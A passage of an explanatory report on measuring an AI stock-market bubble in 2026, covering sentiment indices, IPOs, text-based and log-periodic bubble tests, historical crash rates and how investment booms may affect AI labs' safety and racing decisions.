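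| Discount on closed-end funds, whose shares can trade for less than the investments they own | Small investors want a bigger discount when they are gloomy | −0.23 |
| Extra price investors pay for companies that pay dividends | Cautious investors prefer steady income | −0.32 |

Some of these also rise in a healthy economy, so Baker and Wurgler clean the data before combining them:

1. Compare trading volume with its average over the previous five years, because volume rose for decades as trading became cheaper.
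2. Run a regression that predicts each component from growth in industrial production, consumer spending and employment, and from whether the economy is in recession. Keep only the part that the regression does not explain. If 40 companies list in a month when the economy would predict 30, only the extra 10 count.
3. Express each result in standard deviations, a measure of how far a number typically strays from its average.
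4. Choose the weights that best follow the movement the six have in common. Statisticians call the result the first principal component.

If listings are two standard deviations above average, first-day returns are one standard deviation above and the other measures are average, the index is 2 × 0.24 + 0.29 = 0.77 standard deviations above its own average.

Between 1966 and 2005, high readings of the index tended to come before poor returns. In months that followed a reading more than one standard deviation above average, American shares lost 0.34% on average. After a reading more than one standard deviation below, they gained 1.18%. When every company is weighted equally, which gives small ones more influence, the figures were −0.41% and 2.75%. This suggests that the index measures more than good economic news, because good news should not lead to losses later.

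The index is much less useful as a forecast. Baker and Wurgler call the statistical significance of these gaps modest and say the timing of crashes is very hard to predict. They also used all 40 years of data to set the weights and the average, so nobody could have calculated the same index in 1999. LeCompte, an investment writer, summarises a 2017 review by the economist Guofu Zhou in which this index and other sentiment measures explained between 0% and 12% of the variation in monthly returns.

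The index also works better for some booms than others. Baker and Wurgler expect sentiment to matter most for small, young and unprofitable companies, whose value is hard to judge and whose shares are costly to sell short. But in the early 1970s, investors paid extreme prices for the "Nifty Fifty", a group of large companies with long records of profit. Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet are more like the Nifty Fifty than the internet start-ups of 1999, so the index could stay moderate during a bubble centred on them.

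### Listings and share sales in 2026

SpaceX, a rocket company that also owns the AI lab xAI, raised $85.7 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to Ma (2026), in *AI boom may be on its last legs amid stock volatility*. Anthropic raised roughly $81 billion when it went public that November, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. But the index counts the number of listings, not the money raised, and in past booms more than 100 companies sometimes listed in a month. Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager and former finance professor, is still waiting for a wave of smaller listings like the one in 2021, perhaps five a week.

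Anthropic's first-day gain of 17% was also unremarkable. The average American listing since 1980 has gained a little under 20% on its first day, and the average in 1999 was about 70%. The browser company Netscape gained 108% in 1995. Still, the offering was so large that Anthropic could have raised nearly $14 billion more by selling at the closing price. American share indices fell to seven-month lows that day, so the wider market does not explain the gain. Demand from small investors may have contributed. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares for them.

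New share sales by established companies are a stronger sign of optimism. *'70% chance' we're already in an AI bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Lamont's count that American companies issued $2.4 trillion more in shares than they bought back in the 12 months to 12 November 2026. A year earlier, they bought back $69 billion more than they issued. But SpaceX accounts for $2.2 trillion of that $2.4 trillion, because Lamont counts its full market value instead of the amount it raised. The remaining $192 billion is only about 0.25% of the value of the American market.

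The Magnificent Seven issued a net $276 billion, so all other companies except SpaceX must have bought back about $84 billion more than they issued. Alphabet raised nearly $85 billion in June, and Meta has announced plans to raise almost $98 billion. The change is therefore concentrated in a few companies, including some of the biggest builders of data centres.

Lamont says managers may be selling shares because they think the shares are overpriced or because they need money for data centres, and he told Lichtenberg it "could be both". Baker and Wurgler's method would not distinguish these explanations, because their regressions do not include business investment, the part of the economy that AI has changed most. Heavy borrowing can also hide a rise in share sales. If companies sell $100 billion of shares and $400 billion of bonds, shares make up 20% of the total. If share sales then double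 while bond sales triple, the proportion falls to 14%, which lowers this component of the index.

Lamont nevertheless changed his mind because of the share sales. In January 2026 he did not think the market was in an AI bubble, but by November he put the probability at 70%.

### Asking investors

Researchers can survey investors about their optimism directly, but investors may answer one way and invest another. Bank of America surveys fund managers and subtracts the percentage who hold less technology stock than their benchmark from the percentage who hold more. Lichtenberg reports that the result fell from 37% to 12% in a month in the November survey, the largest drop since June 2006, though managers who held more than their benchmark still outnumbered those who held less.

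The University of Michigan's survey for the same month found consumers worried about an AI bubble. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Consumers Are Now Worried About an AI Bubble, Michigan Survey Says* that sentiment improved among nearly everyone except the households that owned the most shares. The survey closed days before a steep fall in share prices, so sentiment may have worsened since.

Such readings are hard to turn into a rule. The American Association of Individual Investors asks its members each week whether they expect shares to rise. investingLive's *US stock market sentiment is nearing frothy levels. What to watch for* (2025) treats the market as frothy when more than 50% say yes. The proportion reached 52.7% in mid-July 2024, and the S&P 500 then fell 9% in less than a month but soon recovered. A year later, the proportion jumped from 35.1% to 45% in one week as the market reached new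 highs. Companies' long-term prospects rarely change that much in a week, so the survey probably reflects recent price movements as much as considered views about value.

The pessimism in November's surveys is compatible with the large share sales. Companies take months to prepare a sale, so Baker and Wurgler expect sales to lag behind investors' mood. Managers who began planning in an optimistic summer could easily have ended up selling to nervous investors in November.

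### Measuring hype in text

The simplest text measures count words, for example by calculating the percentage of companies that mention AI in their earnings calls. A chip maker reporting orders then counts the same as a restaurant chain trying to sound modern. Word counts can also combine enthusiasm and doubt in one number. According to The Evidence-Based Investor, American searches for "AI bubble" rose 950% in 2025, peaked in early November and had mostly disappeared by mid-January 2026. Worried people probably made many of those searches, so the later fall could mean that fear had faded and hype had grown.

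Another approach compares a company's share of news coverage with its share of the market's value. A company with 12% of the coverage and 8% of the value would score 1.5. *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (Cao et al., 2025) uses a measure of this kind, the Hype Index. Technology and financial companies have high scores over long periods, while utilities and property companies have low ones. A high score for an AI company is therefore informative only if it is high compared with the company's own past scores.

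Tetlock (2007), in *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment*, separated mood from news by tracking stock prices after a newspaper column appeared. If a gloomy column contains real bad news, prices should fall and stay down. If it only spreads gloom, prices should fall and then recover. Using a daily *Wall Street Journal* column, Tetlock found that prices fell after unusual pessimism and then recovered, which is consistent with the column affecting investors' mood without adding information.

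In November 2026, economists at London Business School and the University of Cambridge published the most ambitious text study of the AI boom so far. Grotteria and Othen (2026), in *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*, presented it to business leaders. The study had four steps:

1. The researchers gave a language model about 796,000 articles from *The Economist*. Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026) gives their dates as 1843 to 2013. The model found substantive discussion of financial markets in about 468,000 of them.
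2. It scored each of these articles for signs of a bubble, such as descriptions of euphoria, doubts about valuations and warnings from regulators.
3. The researchers compared the scores with 22 known bubbles in ten countries, including the railway mania of the 1840s and the housing boom before 2008.
4. They used three statistical models, which weighted the scores differently, to convert them into a probability that a bubble was under way.

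Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, reports a bubble probability of 97% for September 2026, compared with 94% before the dot-com crash. The Intellectualist (2026), in *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds*, notes that two alternative models gave about 40%, and that none of these figures is the probability of a crash. Because the estimate depends so heavily on the model, the 97% should be reported alongside the lower figures.

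The researchers also found that journalists exaggerate danger. According to CFi.CN's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026), articles implied an average 20% chance of a major crash within six months, when the true frequency was 5.7%. The index therefore detects when articles express more worry than usual. It signaled in 74% of bubble periods and reduced the error in forecasts of the Nasdaq's return over the next 12 months by 11%.

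The chance that a signal is correct also depends on how often the index gives one in normal times. Suppose bubbles are under way in 100 months out of 1,000. The index would give a signal in 74 of those 100 months. If it also gave one in 10% of the 900 normal months, there would be 90 false alarms, and a signal would mean only a 45% chance of a bubble. If it gave false alarms in 2% of normal months, the chance would be 80%.

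Hindsight could also make the method look more accurate than it is, as it could for the explosive-price tests on the 1990s Nasdaq. Historians mostly apply the word "bubble" to booms that ended badly, so the list of 22 may leave out booms that looked similar but didn't crash. A modern language model may also have been trained on accounts of the 1929 and 2000 crashes, which could influence its scores for articles written before them.

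### The log-periodic power law model

Researchers use the log-periodic power law model to look for prices that accelerate towards a critical date, when a crash is most likely, with corrections that come closer and closer together. The model assumes that this acceleration happens because buyers imitate one another. *ECHO* (Stella, 2026), a University of Bologna thesis on AI investment, traces the model to the mathematics of critical points, at which a physical system suddenly changes state.

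The model describes the logarithm of the price:

ln p = A + B(T − t)ᵐ + C(T − t)ᵐ cos(ω ln(T − t) − φ)

Here p is the price, t is the current date and T is the critical date. A is the logarithm of the price at T. B is negative, and m, a number between 0 and 1, sets how sharply the price accelerates. C, ω and φ set the size, frequency and timing of the swings.

Suppose B is −0.2, m is 0.5 and there are no swings. In the last 36 months before the critical date, the price rises 22% in 11 months, another 22% in the next nine, and then 22% more in each of the following periods of seven, five, three and one months. Under ordinary compound growth, each 22% rise would take the same time. With swings added and ω at about 9, each swing lasts half as long as the one before, so the peaks might come 32, 16, 8 and 4 months before the critical date.

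The model's forecasts have had mixed results. In July 2009 Didier Sornette, a physicist who helped develop it, and several colleagues forecast that a boom in Chinese shares would most likely end between 17 and 27 July. Shanghai's main index peaked on 4 August and fell more than 20% within a month. In 2002 Sornette and a colleague expected American shares to keep falling into 2004, but the S&P 500 rose 26% in 2003. The formula has seven adjustable numbers, so it can fit many price charts that have nothing to do with bubbles, which is one reason Wang and Chen say it needs careful calibration.

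Cao and colleagues add the tone of news and the Hype Index to the formula to label past periods as overpriced or underpriced, and then train a neural network to recognise such periods from market data. When they tested it on American shares from 2018 to 2024, trading on its signals returned about 34% a year, compared with about 14% for the S&P 500. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the network detects bubbles accurately. The labels come from the formula and the hype measures, so the network may only have learned to reproduce the researchers' definition of a bubble.

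A real business can also grow faster than exponentially. On the figures given earlier, Anthropic's revenue grew about 23% a month from September 2025 to February 2026, and about 35% a month from February to June.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

Researchers can also estimate hype afterwards by comparing forecasts with outcomes. A single miss proves little, but forecasters who use the evidence well should not keep missing in the same direction.

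| Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's chief executive, 2013: the Watson AI system could earn $10 billion a year within ten years | In 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of Watson's health business | Too high |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: AI would outperform radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them | Hospitals were still training and hiring them in 2021 | Too high |
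| Professional forecasters, 2021: the best AI would score about 13% on MATH, a test of competition problems, by June 2022 | 50% | Too low |
| Expert forecasters, 2022: a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | It did so in July 2025 | Too low |
| Anthropic, October 2025: revenue at a yearly rate of $20–26 billion by the end of 2026 | $67 billion by the third quarter | Too low |
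| Société Générale: Meta, Alphabet and Oracle would need to raise $86 billion between them in 2026 | Alphabet alone raised nearly $85 billion in June | Too low |

The researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned the MATH forecast, and the Forecasting Research Institute collected the Olympiad forecast. Reuters reported Anthropic's targets, and Fortune (2026) reported the Société Générale estimate in January.

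In these cases, people overestimated how quickly AI would change a profession or make money for a particular company. In recent years, forecasters have more often underestimated AI's abilities and the labs' sales. Anthropic's sales were more than twice its best case, so anyone who dismissed that target as hype was badly wrong. But these are well-known examples, and people remember spectacular misses. A fair measure would need a large collection of forecasts, each with a number and a date, recorded before anyone knew the result.

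Even a good collection would be of little help in judging current share prices. Anthropic's listing price depends on about ten years of growth, so nobody can calculate the full error until 2036.

### When the technology is improving too

The main objection to every measure of hype is that attention and share prices also rise when a technology improves. Fortune (2026) reported in June that shares in the memory-chip makers Micron and SK Hynix had gained 87.8% and 78.6% in May. Each company made up less than 1% of an index of world shares, yet together they produced 17% of its gain that month. In Lamont's 31 years of data, these were the largest and fourth-largest contributions by companies of that size. Although the rise looks like a mania, part of it was probably a sensible response to demand, since Micron reported strong earnings in June. In the same week, SK Hynix said it planned to slow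 its AI memory business, and its shares helped pull down the South Korean market.

Baker and Wurgler address the objection by using regressions to remove what the economy explains. An analyst could add AI investment to these regressions, but a bubble can raise investment too. Chen and colleagues faced the same problem when they adjusted explosive-price tests for technology.

Tetlock's method, which checks whether prices later recover, avoids that difficulty but takes time. It works well for a daily column, which offers thousands of examples within a few years. But there has been only one AI boom of this size, and even a crash would not prove it had been a bubble.

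Comparing companies gives the cleanest evidence. Stella recalls that in the late 1990s a company's shares could jump after it just added ".com" to its name. The internet was no more useful the next day and the company's business was the same, so better technology could not explain the jump. Researchers could run the same test on companies that add "AI" to their names without changing their products, but it would mostly measure hype around small companies. It would reveal little about whether investors are too optimistic about Nvidia or Anthropic.

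## How often have bubble warnings been right?

When shares in an American industry have doubled within two years and far outperformed the rest of the market, they have crashed in the following two years about half the time. Whole national markets have crashed much less often after doubling. Individual warnings are harder to judge, because prices can keep rising for years before a crash, as they did after Greenspan's "irrational exuberance" speech in 1996. Technology shares are still well above their level when warnings of an AI bubble began in 2023, despite steep falls in June and November 2026.

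### Industries whose shares doubled

Fama argues that nobody has found a systematic way to identify bubbles, since shares that have soared do not go on to earn unusually low returns on average. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) tested this on 48 American industries from 1926 to 2014. It defined a run-up as an industry's shares returning at least 100% over two years and beating the market by at least 100 percentage points over the same period. The shares also had to have gained at least 50% over five years, which excluded recoveries from a slump. It defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% from any point in the next two years.

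Of 40 run-ups, 21 ended in a crash. In an ordinary two-year period, the chance of a crash was 14%. The study then repeated the analysis with different thresholds and with industries in other countries.

| Minimum gain over two years | American run-ups | Crashed | Run-ups elsewhere | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
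| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

The risk of a crash rises with the size of the run-up in both samples, although the American figures for the largest run-ups come from very few cases. In 17 of the 21 crashes, the industry lost at least 20% in a single month.

Fama was nevertheless right about average returns. The 21 industries that crashed lost 42% over two years and the 19 that didn't crash gained 46%, so the average return was about zero, the same as the market's. Health care was one of the 19. Its shares had doubled by April 1978 and gained another 70% in the next two years. Even the industries that crashed took six months on average to reach their peak, and rose another 30% before they did. A short seller who correctly identified the bubble in computer hardware could have gone bankrupt before it burst, because the shares more than doubled in the 17 months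 after the industry met the test in March 1999. The shares then lost two thirds of their value.

Comparing these returns with the market's makes them look better than they were, because the whole market tended to do badly after a run-up. Over two years, the 40 industries returned 10 percentage points less than Treasury bills (short-term government debt), whereas industries ordinarily returned 21 points more. The 10-point shortfall could be due to chance, but the evidence is stronger for run-ups of 150% or more. In the year after these larger run-ups, shares returned 17 points less than Treasury bills in America and 18 points less elsewhere.

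### What separated crashes from survivors

Greenwood and colleagues also compared the two groups of American industries at the moment each run-up first met the test.

| Feature | Crashed | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Price gain in the second year, as a percentage of the starting price | 123% | 91% |
| Change in the industry's volatility ranking over the past year | Up 9 percentile points | Down 3 |
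| Companies that had recently listed or issued at least 5% more shares | 34% | 22% |
| CAPE of the American market | 25 | 19 |
| Trading volume, ranked against other companies | 67th percentile | 70th percentile |

Younger companies had also outperformed older ones in the industries that crashed, but not in those that survived. Trading volume was high in both groups, so it did not help to tell them apart. Sales growth did not help either, since industries with fast-growing sales crashed about as often as they survived. This matters for AI because fast-growing revenue is one of the main arguments for current share prices.

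These patterns rest on 11 features and only 40 run-ups, so some could be coincidences. Under the strictest correction for this, only the acceleration in price remained significant in the American data. A looser correction, which accepts that about one finding in ten may be false, left six features significant. The run-ups were also not independent, since eight of the 21 crashes came from two booms, those of the late 1920s and the late 1990s.

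It is hard to say which row of the first table fits AI. Nvidia's shares have risen twentyfold since 2022, which would easily pass the test, but the test is for industries. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, gained nearly 60% in the two years to its peak in October 2026, but it beat the S&P 500 by far less than 50 percentage points, so it would not qualify even for the first row. The chip industry is a much likelier candidate. The other features also conflict. The market's CAPE of about 41 is far above the average for either group, but a few very large companies account for most of the recent share sales, whereas the study counted how many companies were selling shares.

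### Whole markets that doubled

Booms in entire national markets have been less dangerous. In *Bubble Investing*, Goetzmann (2015) studied stock markets around the world from 1900 to 2014 and found 72 cases in which a market doubled in a single year. Only three of those markets halved the next year (Argentina in 1977, Austria in 1924 and Poland in 1994), while six doubled again. Five years after the boom, 15% were below half their peak-year level and 27% had at least doubled.

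The result was similar for slower booms. In 460 cases, a market doubled over three years, and about 10% of those markets had halved five years later, compared with 6% of markets in general.

Goetzmann's figures are lower partly because a national market contains many industries, which rarely all crash together. He also required a fall of 50%, while Greenwood and colleagues required 40%. He compared prices at two dates, so he did not count a market that halved and then recovered within the five years. Greenwood and colleagues counted a fall at any point, so their figures are more useful to anyone who might need to raise money while prices are low.

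*Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) identifies 65 months in which the market had doubled over the previous three years. The market lost the whole gain within five years in 10 of those cases and doubled again in seven. Many of the three-year periods overlap, so the 65 cases may represent only a few separate booms.

Greenwood and colleagues found that a run-up in an industry's stock prices made a crash more likely but not a further boom. But Goetzmann and colleagues, who studied industries whose prices doubled within 12 months, found that both crashes and further booms became more likely because prices became more volatile.

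### Warnings from 1996 to 2026

According to Schwab's *What Is a Market Bubble?*, Shiller told Greenspan over lunch in December 1996 that share prices were irrationally high. Greenspan gave his speech two days later. The S&P 500 roughly doubled over about the next three years and then, as Advisor Perspectives (2026) notes, lost nearly half its value. Even at its lowest close in 2002, it was about 4% higher than on the day of the speech. The Nasdaq did fall below its level on that day, but it did not reach its low until October 2002, nearly six years later. Neither index fell 40% within two years of the speech, so the warning was a false alarm by the standard of Greenwood and colleagues.

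Warnings about AI have a similar record so far. In May 2023 Michael Hartnett, a strategist at Bank of America, called AI a "baby bubble". The ECB warned of a possible AI-related bubble in November 2024, according to investingLive's *ECB sounds warning on "bubble" in AI stocks* (2024). A year later its vice-president, Luis de Guindos, spoke of the risk of an "accident" but said companies were healthier than in the dot-com era, Digital Journal reports.

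| Warning | Nasdaq Composite at the time | Change by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hartnett, May 2023 | About 12,700 | Up 90% |
| ECB, November 2024 | About 19,000 | Up 27% |
| ECB, November 2025 | About 23,200 | Up 4% |

The index fell by 24% between December 2024 and April 2025, but the main cause was President Trump's tariffs, and it had recovered by the end of June. A fall after a warning does not show that the warning identified the right danger. It is too early to judge the 2025 warning, because its two-year period does not end until November 2027.

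The market fell sharply several times in 2026. On 5 June the Nasdaq Composite lost 4.18%, its worst day since April 2025, after strong employment figures and heavy selling of AI shares, according to The News International's *Nasdaq posts biggest drop since 2025 as investors dump AI stocks* (2026). Chip makers' shares plunged worldwide on 23 June, according to ABC News' *Tech stocks are plummeting. Is AI to blame?* (2026). Yet the Nasdaq reached a record on 6 October, so anyone who thought the June falls marked the end of the boom was at least three months early.

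By 2 November the Nasdaq 100 had fallen at least 10% from a recent peak for the third time in 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Nasdaq-100 tumbles into its third correction this year as AI worries mount* (2026). Three days later the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) attributes that fall to Democratic gains in the midterm elections, which made investors fear tighter control of AI and delays to data centres. During trading on 25 November, the Nasdaq 100 was 20% below its peak, a loss of more than $8.5 trillion. Six chip companies accounted for over 60% of the decline, according to 凤凰网's *纳指100逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元灰飞烟灭* (2026).

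The index then recovered some of its losses. It stood at about 26,900 on 4 December, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally* (2026), roughly 15% below its peak of about 31,500. It would have to fall another 30% from that level to meet the 40% definition of a crash.

AI shares fell again that day, after reports that OpenAI's revenue had barely grown in two months. Revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The shortfall supports those who doubted the revenue forecasts, but the fall in share prices does not prove there was a bubble, because bad news about future profits also lowers fundamental value.

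### How prices can fall without a bubble

Andersson and colleagues argue that prices may fall even when the news is good, because investors require a higher return once the whole economy depends on a technology. The argument comes from a model that Pastor and Veronesi published in 2009.

Suppose a company will make a single payment per share, of $150 if a new technology works or $50 if it fails. Ignoring interest, investors will pay the probability-weighted average of the two payments while the technology is small. Once the whole economy depends on it, failure would make everyone poorer, and an extra dollar matters more to poorer people. If a dollar is worth twice as much to investors after a failure, they give that outcome double weight when they price the share. With a 60% chance of success, the price is (0.6 × 150 + 2 × 0.4 × 50) ÷ (0.6 + 2 × 0.4), or about $93.

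| Stage | Chance of success | Expected payment | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiment | 30% | $80 | $80 |
| Good results, still small | 50% | $100 | $100 |
| Whole economy depends on it | 60% | $110 | $93 |

The price rises by 25% and then falls by 7%, although the technology's prospects improve throughout and every price is fair. The price would not have fallen if better news had raised the chance of success above two thirds, because the price in the last stage would then have been over $100.

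In the full model, investors learn gradually how productive the technology is, and the price can start falling before the economy adopts it, because adoption is becoming more likely. The swings are largest for technologies that, like AI, are very uncertain and spread quickly. Pastor and Veronesi found support for the model in the spread of American railways before 1861 and of the internet from 1992 to 2005.

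However, the model does not easily explain returns after the largest run-ups. In the model, investors hold risky shares only if they expect to earn more on them than on safe assets, but Greenwood and colleagues found that after gains of 150% or more, shares did worse than Treasury bills on average. Over-optimism explains that more easily, and Andersson and colleagues present it as a second possible cause of a correction. Their forecast is also hard to disprove because it gives neither a date nor a size for the correction. The falls of November 2026 are consistent with it, but they followed disappointing news about spending and politics, which could have lowered prices without changing the return investors require.

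### Planning with an imperfect alarm

A warning can be useful even if it is often wrong. Suppose the chance of a crash in the next two years is 20%, and a test gives an alarm before 70% of crashes but also in 40% of periods without a crash. Out of 1,000 two-year periods, 200 end in a crash, and the test gives an alarm before 140 of them. It also gives 320 false alarms in the other 800. A crash therefore follows 140 of the 460 alarms, or about 30%. Without an alarm, the chance of a crash is 60 in 540, or about 11%.

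Whether the difference between 11% and 30% matters depends on the cost of preparing. Suppose a crash would cost an AI lab $100 million if it were unprepared and nothing if it were prepared. Preparations that cost $5 million are worth making whatever the test result, and those that cost $40 million are not worth making even after an alarm. The alarm should change the decision only if preparing costs between about $11 million and $30 million. A second test would help if it used different evidence, but many bubble tests rely on the same prices and would tend to be wrong at the same time.

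A lab or regulator should therefore take cheap precautions early. A lab might, for example, hold more cash or avoid purchase commitments it could not meet if its revenue stopped growing. Waiting for confirmation is risky. In nine of the 21 American crashes, prices started to fall within three months of the run-up first meeting the test, while a test for explosive prices can take about eight months to confirm a bubble.

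The same reasoning is an argument against drastic action on a weak signal. Nesvisky (2016), in *Market Bubbles*, explains that Goetzmann's results present regulators with a trade-off, because deflating a boom might prevent a financial crisis but could also stop useful investment in a new technology. Deflating a boom is costly if most booms would not have ended in a crash. Planning for a crash costs little by comparison, and a regulator can do it without first deciding whether there is a bubble.

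## How could a boom change what AI labs decide about safety?

A boom can make AI labs less careful, because they lose more by delaying and face more rivals with funding. It can also make them more careful, because a rich lab can hire safety researchers and has enough money to wait. Labs moved in both directions in 2026. Anthropic dropped a promise to pause unilaterally, and OpenAI held back a model it had planned to release. Competition between labs explains most such decisions at least as well as pressure from investors does, and the public facts are rarely enough to tell which was the cause.

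### The cost of delay

Suppose a lab worth $1.5 trillion could test a model for three more months, but the delay would lower the company's value by 3%. Its shareholders would lose $45 billion. Shareholders of a lab worth a third as much would lose $15 billion. A loss of about 3% is plausible, because receiving every future profit three months late would lower the company's value by 2.4% at a discount rate of 10% a year, and a few customers leaving for a rival could account for the rest.

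An accident would cost a more valuable company more, so the larger sum does not by itself make a lab less careful. Suppose the extra testing would cut the chance of an accident by five percentage points, and the accident would destroy 80% of the company's value. The testing would then save an average of 4% of the company's value and cost 3%, so it would be worth doing at either lab.

A lab's size affects its decision when managers also care about harm that doesn't show up in the share price. Suppose instead that the testing would cut by one percentage point the chance of an accident that costs the public $2 trillion and the company nothing. Managers who count the public's losses as their own would value the testing at $20 billion. Managers with the same values would therefore do it at the smaller lab, where it costs $15 billion, and skip it at the larger one, where it costs $45 billion. This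 would happen even if the labs were fairly priced, but a bubble would make it worse by inflating the cost of delay.

### Managers and staff

Managers may also invest to please optimistic investors, which the economists Christopher Polk and Paola Sapienza call catering. If investors overvalue a certain kind of project, a company that starts one can raise its share price for a while even if the project loses money. Managers gain most from this when their shareholders plan to sell soon. A lab could cater to investors by rushing out an eye-catching model or by avoiding a delay that would look like weakness. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes the risk that analysts would call Anthropic slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first, even if Anthropic had made the right decision. Unlike the cost of delay, catering depends on investors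 mispricing the company.

Staff who own shares also lose money from a delay. An employee with $2 million in shares would lose $60,000 if the price fell 3%. Anthropic's seven co-founders own about 240 million shares each, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, so each would lose about $600 million from the same fall. But each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and would lose about $120 million on the $4 billion they would keep.

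OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is the clearest example of staff power at a lab. The company's non-profit board, which had the legal power to override investors, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, which forced the board to bring him back within five days. The dispute had threatened a planned sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Staff may have wanted to protect that sale, but they may also have trusted Altman or feared that the company would collapse.

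### More money for rivals

Cheap capital also pays for competitors. SpaceX, Alphabet and Anthropic each raised more than $80 billion by selling shares in 2026. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out a model of such a race that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. It works as follows:

1. Each lab has a capability, which depends on its talent, money and other resources.
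2. Each lab chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that it avoids disaster if it wins.
3. Safety slows a lab down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The highest score wins.
4. A disaster leaves every lab with nothing.

Suppose lab A has a capability of 0.8 and lab B has 0.5, both know this, and losing to a rival is as bad for each as a disaster. If A chose a safety level of 0.6, its score would be 0.2, and B could win with a safety level just under 0.3. To prevent this, A has to cut its safety level to 0.3, the size of its lead, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

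In general, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by the loss a lab suffers when a rival wins safely, where that loss is a share of the value of winning. Capital can change both the lead and the loss.

| Change | Lead | Loss if a rival wins safely | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 100% | 0.3 | 70% |
| Investors fund the laggard, which nearly catches up | 0.1 | 100% | 0.1 | 90% |
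| Investors fund only the leader | 0.6 | 100% | 0.6 | 40% |
| Labs own shares in one another | 0.3 | 50% | 0.6 | 40% |

The percentages are illustrative, but the direction of each effect matters. A boom raises the danger if it helps laggards catch up, and lowers it if the money goes mainly to the leader. More entrants also raise the danger. If capabilities are spread at random between 0 and 1 and labs consider losing the race as bad as a disaster, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two labs, 75% with three and 83% with five. Money has reached several leading labs at once, which is more dangerous than if it had gone mainly to one. The cross-shareholdings that make AI revenue hard to judge may reduce the danger a little, since Google owns part of Anthropic and would share in its success.

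The model is crude because the labs choose only once and safety only slows them down, whereas in reality customers will pay for a reliable product. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can stop developing at any time. Each company compares the percentage increase in its profits from further development with the chance that it would cause a disaster. Suppose another month of development would permanently raise a company's profits by 2%. If that month carried a 1% chance of disaster, the company would continue whatever its rival did. If the chance were 3%, it would stop, provided its rival stopped too.

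Tripling every profit would not change this comparison, because the company compares percentages. A boom makes the companies go further only if it increases the reward for being ahead. So the level of share prices matters less than the belief that one lab will take most of the market. However, the model counts the companies' lost profits but not harm to the public, which is where size mattered in the earlier example.

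The result also depends on what companies know about their rivals. If each company learns immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If the news travels too slowly, or each thinks the other will probably never stop, both may race until disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result, in which fear of coming second makes companies deploy early no matter how large the catastrophe would be. Waiting gives a company little protection from a shared catastrophe if its rival goes ahead.

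In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed, but said a deal to pause would be very hard to enforce.

### What money can do for safety

Ample money also helps safety by paying for researchers and computing power to study risks, and by removing the need to release a model early to cover costs. It can let a lab build a reputation for safety that attracts customers and staff. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls this a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety.

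How much a boom's extra funding for safety research helps depends on what else the boom pays for. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion on making models more capable and $500 million on safety, and a boom triples both. Safety research gains $1 billion, but it has to keep up with models that improve much faster. The extra funding therefore helps more if safety work was short of money than if it was short of time.

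It is unclear whether investors reward caution. SAN suggested that a high price for Anthropic's shares would signal that the market values safety, but Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that some investors would discount the shares because Anthropic has a legal duty to the public as well as to shareholders. The shares sold above the expected range, so other attractions outweighed any such discount. The price is weak evidence that investors reward safety, because buyers may simply have wanted a company whose revenue had risen thirteenfold in just over a year.

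### Anthropic's pause commitment

A lab might change a safety decision because of investors, competition, or a change in its own beliefs. If investors are responsible, we would expect the change when the lab is raising money or its share price is at risk, even without a close rival. If competition is responsible, we would expect the change to follow rivals' progress, and the lab to accept limits that apply to every lab. If the lab's beliefs have changed, we would expect new evidence to come first, and the lab to sometimes act on it to its own disadvantage. The first two explanations overlap because investors fund the competition.

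In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause on its own. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. The company also cited the lack of regulation and the difficulty of proving how dangerous a model is. It still promised to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

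Critics thought Anthropic had dropped its promise just when it might have to keep it. The timing fits their view, since Anthropic had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion less than two weeks earlier. When it made the promise, it was worth about $5 billion. By the 3% rule, a three-month pause would have cost its shareholders about $150 million in 2023 and $11 billion in 2026.

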